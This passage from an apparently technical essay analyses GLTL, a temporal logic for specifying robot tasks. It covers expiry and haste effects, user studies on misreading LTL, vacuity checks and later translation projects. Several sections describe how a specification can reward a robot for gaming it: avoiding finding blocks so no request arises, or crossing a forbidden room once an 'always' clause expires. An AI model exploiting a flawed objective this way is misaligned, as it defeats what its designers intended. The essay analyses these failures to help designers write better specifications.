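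A safer specification would put the prohibition in its own clause, such as □_μ ¬r, where r means "a red block is in the bin". Putting a red block in the bin before that operator expires would then immediately make the whole formula false. If nobody flips the coins during execution, the robot has a reason to obey the clause the whole time it is working.

### Haste, postponement and expiry

Even a formula without such mistakes can mean something other than what the designer intended, because the random horizon changes the task.

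The most familiar effect is haste, because earlier success always scores higher. This is why the robot with the vase took the risky route. A robot can also have less reason to check its work. At μ = 0.01, a robot that could spend ten steps checking that the room ahead isn't the forbidden one should do so only if the check removes a risk of more than about 10% (own calculation).

GLTL's preference for speed is often welcome, because people who give a robot an order usually want it carried out soon. Oh and colleagues use ordinary LTL, which does not favour finishing sooner, but they add a small penalty for every step and choose the plan with the fewest actions. However, designers who write "eventually" in GLTL may not realise that they have also penalised each step.

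By the same arithmetic, a plan can score higher on an "always" formula by postponing a harm than by trying to prevent it. Suppose a valve is about to fail and flood a room. The robot can patch the valve, and the patch will hold until reading 300 and then fail. Or it can replace the valve, which solves the problem nine times in ten and otherwise causes the flood at once. For □_μ ¬flood with μ = 0.01, the patch scores 0.95 and the replacement 0.90. In LTL, the patch scores 0 and the replacement 0.90. Lowering μ only increases how long the patch must hold to outscore the replacement, to about 2,300 steps at μ = 0.001 (own calculations).

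Delaying a flood can be worthwhile. If a plumber will arrive before reading 300, the patch is the better choice, and an LTL formula that treats a flood tomorrow and a flood in ten years as equally bad is hardly sensible either. A designer who wants prevention can require the valve's replacement as an event. Adding ◇_μ replaced to the formula gives a score of 0.89 for replacing the valve by reading 2 and 0 for patching it forever (own calculation).

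Another surprise is that expiry satisfies "always". For the robot that must reach the blue room and stay out of the red one, the formula is ◇_μ blue ∧ □_μ ¬red. In about 8% of runs along the longer route, the "always" expires before the robot arrives (own calculation). In the joint MDP, the robot can see the expiry and is then free to cut through the red room. Turning the coins off during execution prevents this here, but it can make other tasks impossible, as with the robot at the gate. "Until" is the better operator for "avoid this on the way there", because with ¬red U_μ blue, expiry ends the run as a failure.

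This leaves μ, which designers can't easily judge on sight. They can work it out from an acceptable trade between delay and risk, but a formula with several operators has several such numbers, and they interact. Examples are easier to judge. The compiled machine gives the satisfaction probability of any run, so a tool could show the designer pairs of runs and mark the one with the higher probability. Anyone who saw that "eventually blue and not always red" gives the run through the red room the higher probability would notice the mistake, without knowing any logic.

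### How people misread temporal logic

Designers make many mistakes even in LTL, which has no μ. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied these mistakes in *Little Tricky Logic*, after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and the audience didn't notice. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights.

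*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added beginners and specialists. It also included questions about LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. The questions differed between groups, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
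| First study: 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| First study: 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First study: 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up: 31 beginners, before any lecture | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up: 24 people at or linked to a symposium on LTLf | 20% | 34% |

Even specialists got about a third of the formulas wrong when they had to write them, although they were short of time and some of the questions were about LTLf. The tasks were also much simpler than a real robot's.

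Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built a free online tutor around these findings and reported more recent data from it in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake, in 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume an "always" that wasn't there. Another 19% involved misplaced or confused temporal operators, including "always" used for "eventually".

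*STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023) tested whether people, including some with no training in formal methods, could use temporal formulas to judge if a system would behave safely. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are. This weakens one of the main arguments for formulas over reward functions. The formulas in the 2017 paper look more natural than a list of weights, but that doesn't mean people will understand them.

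### Which mistakes carry over to GLTL

Nobody in these studies used GLTL, but it has the same operators as LTL and nearly the same grammar, so designers will probably make most of the same mistakes. For example, a designer who writes b → ◇_μ g and forgets the "always" in front has required a reply only to a request at reading 1, as in LTL.

The confusion about "until" also carries over. Many people wrongly believe that "p until q" is true if p holds forever and q never happens. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when reading formulas, as did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. This matters for Gopalan and colleagues' block formula, since "scan until a block is outside the bin" is false if people stop putting blocks on the table, which the robot can't control. In the compiled machine, a robot that scans an empty table forever scores only about 0.50 (own calculation).

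A designer who wants the weaker meaning can write it in GLTL as

¬(¬q U_μ (¬p ∧ ¬q)),

or "p doesn't fail before q happens". The negation swaps accept and reject, so expiry now counts as success. With this version in the block formula, the robot at the empty table scores 1 (own derivation).

Redundant clauses that are harmless in LTL can make a formula less likely to be true in GLTL. As Greenman and colleagues note, someone who is unsure about "until" may write "p until q, and eventually q". The extra clause changes nothing in LTL, but in GLTL it adds another random time limit, which may expire before q happens. If q first happens at reading 101 and μ is 0.01, "p until q" is true with probability 0.37, and the version with the extra clause with probability 0.13 (own calculations). Even repeating a clause word for word lowers the probability. Designers therefore can't check a GLTL formula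 by rewriting it in a form that would be equivalent in LTL.

A formula that is a mistake in LTL can be correct in GLTL. Beginners sometimes write "(always red) until blue" when they mean "red until blue". In LTL, unless blue holds at the start, this requires red to continue forever, even after blue arrives. Greenman and colleagues point out that some of these formulas would be right if the part before "until" applied only to the beginning of the run. GLTL's compiled machine works this way, because it drops the inner "always" once blue arrives. If red holds for ten readings and blue replaces it at the eleventh, the machine gives (□_μ red) U_μ blue a score of 0.90, the same as red U_μ blue. The shared-coin definition gives it about 0.01, and LTL gives it 0 (own calculations). So whether the formula says what the beginner meant depends on which definition of GLTL the software uses.

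The compiled machine also partly matches another common expectation. Asked to specify that a light is on exactly once, several researchers wrote a formula starting "eventually red, and then…" and assumed that it referred to the first time the light came on. In LTL, it can refer to any time the light is on. The machine starts with the first red reading but tries again at a later one if that attempt fails.

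The results for LTLf are probably the closest guide to mistakes specific to expiry. When a run ends, an unfinished "eventually" is false and an unbroken "always" is true, as when an operator expires in GLTL. The follow-up study gives the example of a philosopher who has to eat her ice cream before it melts. If the run ends when it melts, a short formula is enough, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats", whereas ordinary LTL needs extra clauses to describe the melting. But people made errors specific to finite runs, especially about how many steps a formula requires. In 21% of cases, the specialists also misjudged whether an equation between LTL formulas still held for finite runs. GLTL will probably be harder for its users because each operator ends at its own random time, whereas all LTLf operators end together, but nobody tested this in these studies.

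### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

A formula can also be satisfied vacuously, meaning that part of it makes no difference to whether it is true. The usual example is the response pattern □(b → ◇g). If no request b ever comes, the formula is true even if the agent does nothing.

This matters more for a learning agent than for someone checking a finished program, because the agent may be able to influence whether requests come. Suppose b means "the robot has found a block" and g means "the table is clear". A robot that never scans the table never finds a block. In LTL, it does as well as one that scans and tidies diligently, since both satisfy the formula with probability 1.

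GLTL wrongly breaks the tie in favor of the robot that never looks. With both expiry probabilities at 0.01, that robot still scores 1, while one that finds a block every 100 readings and clears it five readings later scores 0.93, as calculated earlier for requests and replies. The best policy is therefore to avoid finding any blocks. Adding "keep scanning" as a recurrence formula is of limited help, because the compiled machine still gives half the full score for never scanning. It is safer to have the robot's surroundings trigger the scan, or to build the scan into the environment, than to let the robot choose whether to scan.

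Engineers have long used vacuity checkers to find parts of LTL formulas that make no difference. A checker would flag "eventually blue and not always red", because deleting "not always red" changes nothing. A similar test for GLTL could compare the scores of typical runs with and without each clause. But, as Greenman and colleagues warn, a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. The block formula is an example, since its "until" clause has a large effect but not the intended one.

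Another check is to translate the formula back into English. Prasad and colleagues' tutor does this automatically, using fixed phrases for common patterns and translating the rest symbol by symbol. They admit that the symbol-by-symbol translations can be confusing, as in "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". When a user writes the wrong formula, the tutor shows a concrete run that satisfies either the right formula or the wrong one, but not both. This seems a better model for a GLTL tool.

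### What later projects used instead

The Brown group continued to translate English into temporal logic but moved away from GLTL. This was easy because Gopalan and colleagues had designed the translation to work with other versions of LTL and other planners.

Oh and colleagues collected 810 commands from 120 workers for 27 formulas, and expanded them to 6,185 commands for 343 formulas. Their system turns an ordinary LTL formula into an automaton and splits the task into stages. In each stage, the robot gets a large reward for reaching the next part of the task, a large penalty for breaking a constraint and a small penalty for every other step. They tested it on a drone in a two-floor space. The formula no longer expires, so a constraint can't lapse while the robot is working, but the designer must again choose rewards and penalties. The network also still made translation errors, sometimes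 turning "until you go to landmark 1, always avoid the blue room" into an instruction to avoid the landmark until reaching the blue room.

Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020), in *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, trained a system to translate English into LTL using sentences paired with examples of the robot's path instead of hand-written formulas. If the paths are correct, this avoids teaching the network a mistake like "not always red". *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) and *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) also translate into LTL, and the second cites the GLTL paper. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) explains that translation is needed because ordinary users can't reasonably be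 expected to supply a formula.

GLTL appears in the first claim of a June 2021 patent on the method of Gopalan and colleagues. Researchers still cite the 2017 paper, for instance in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026).
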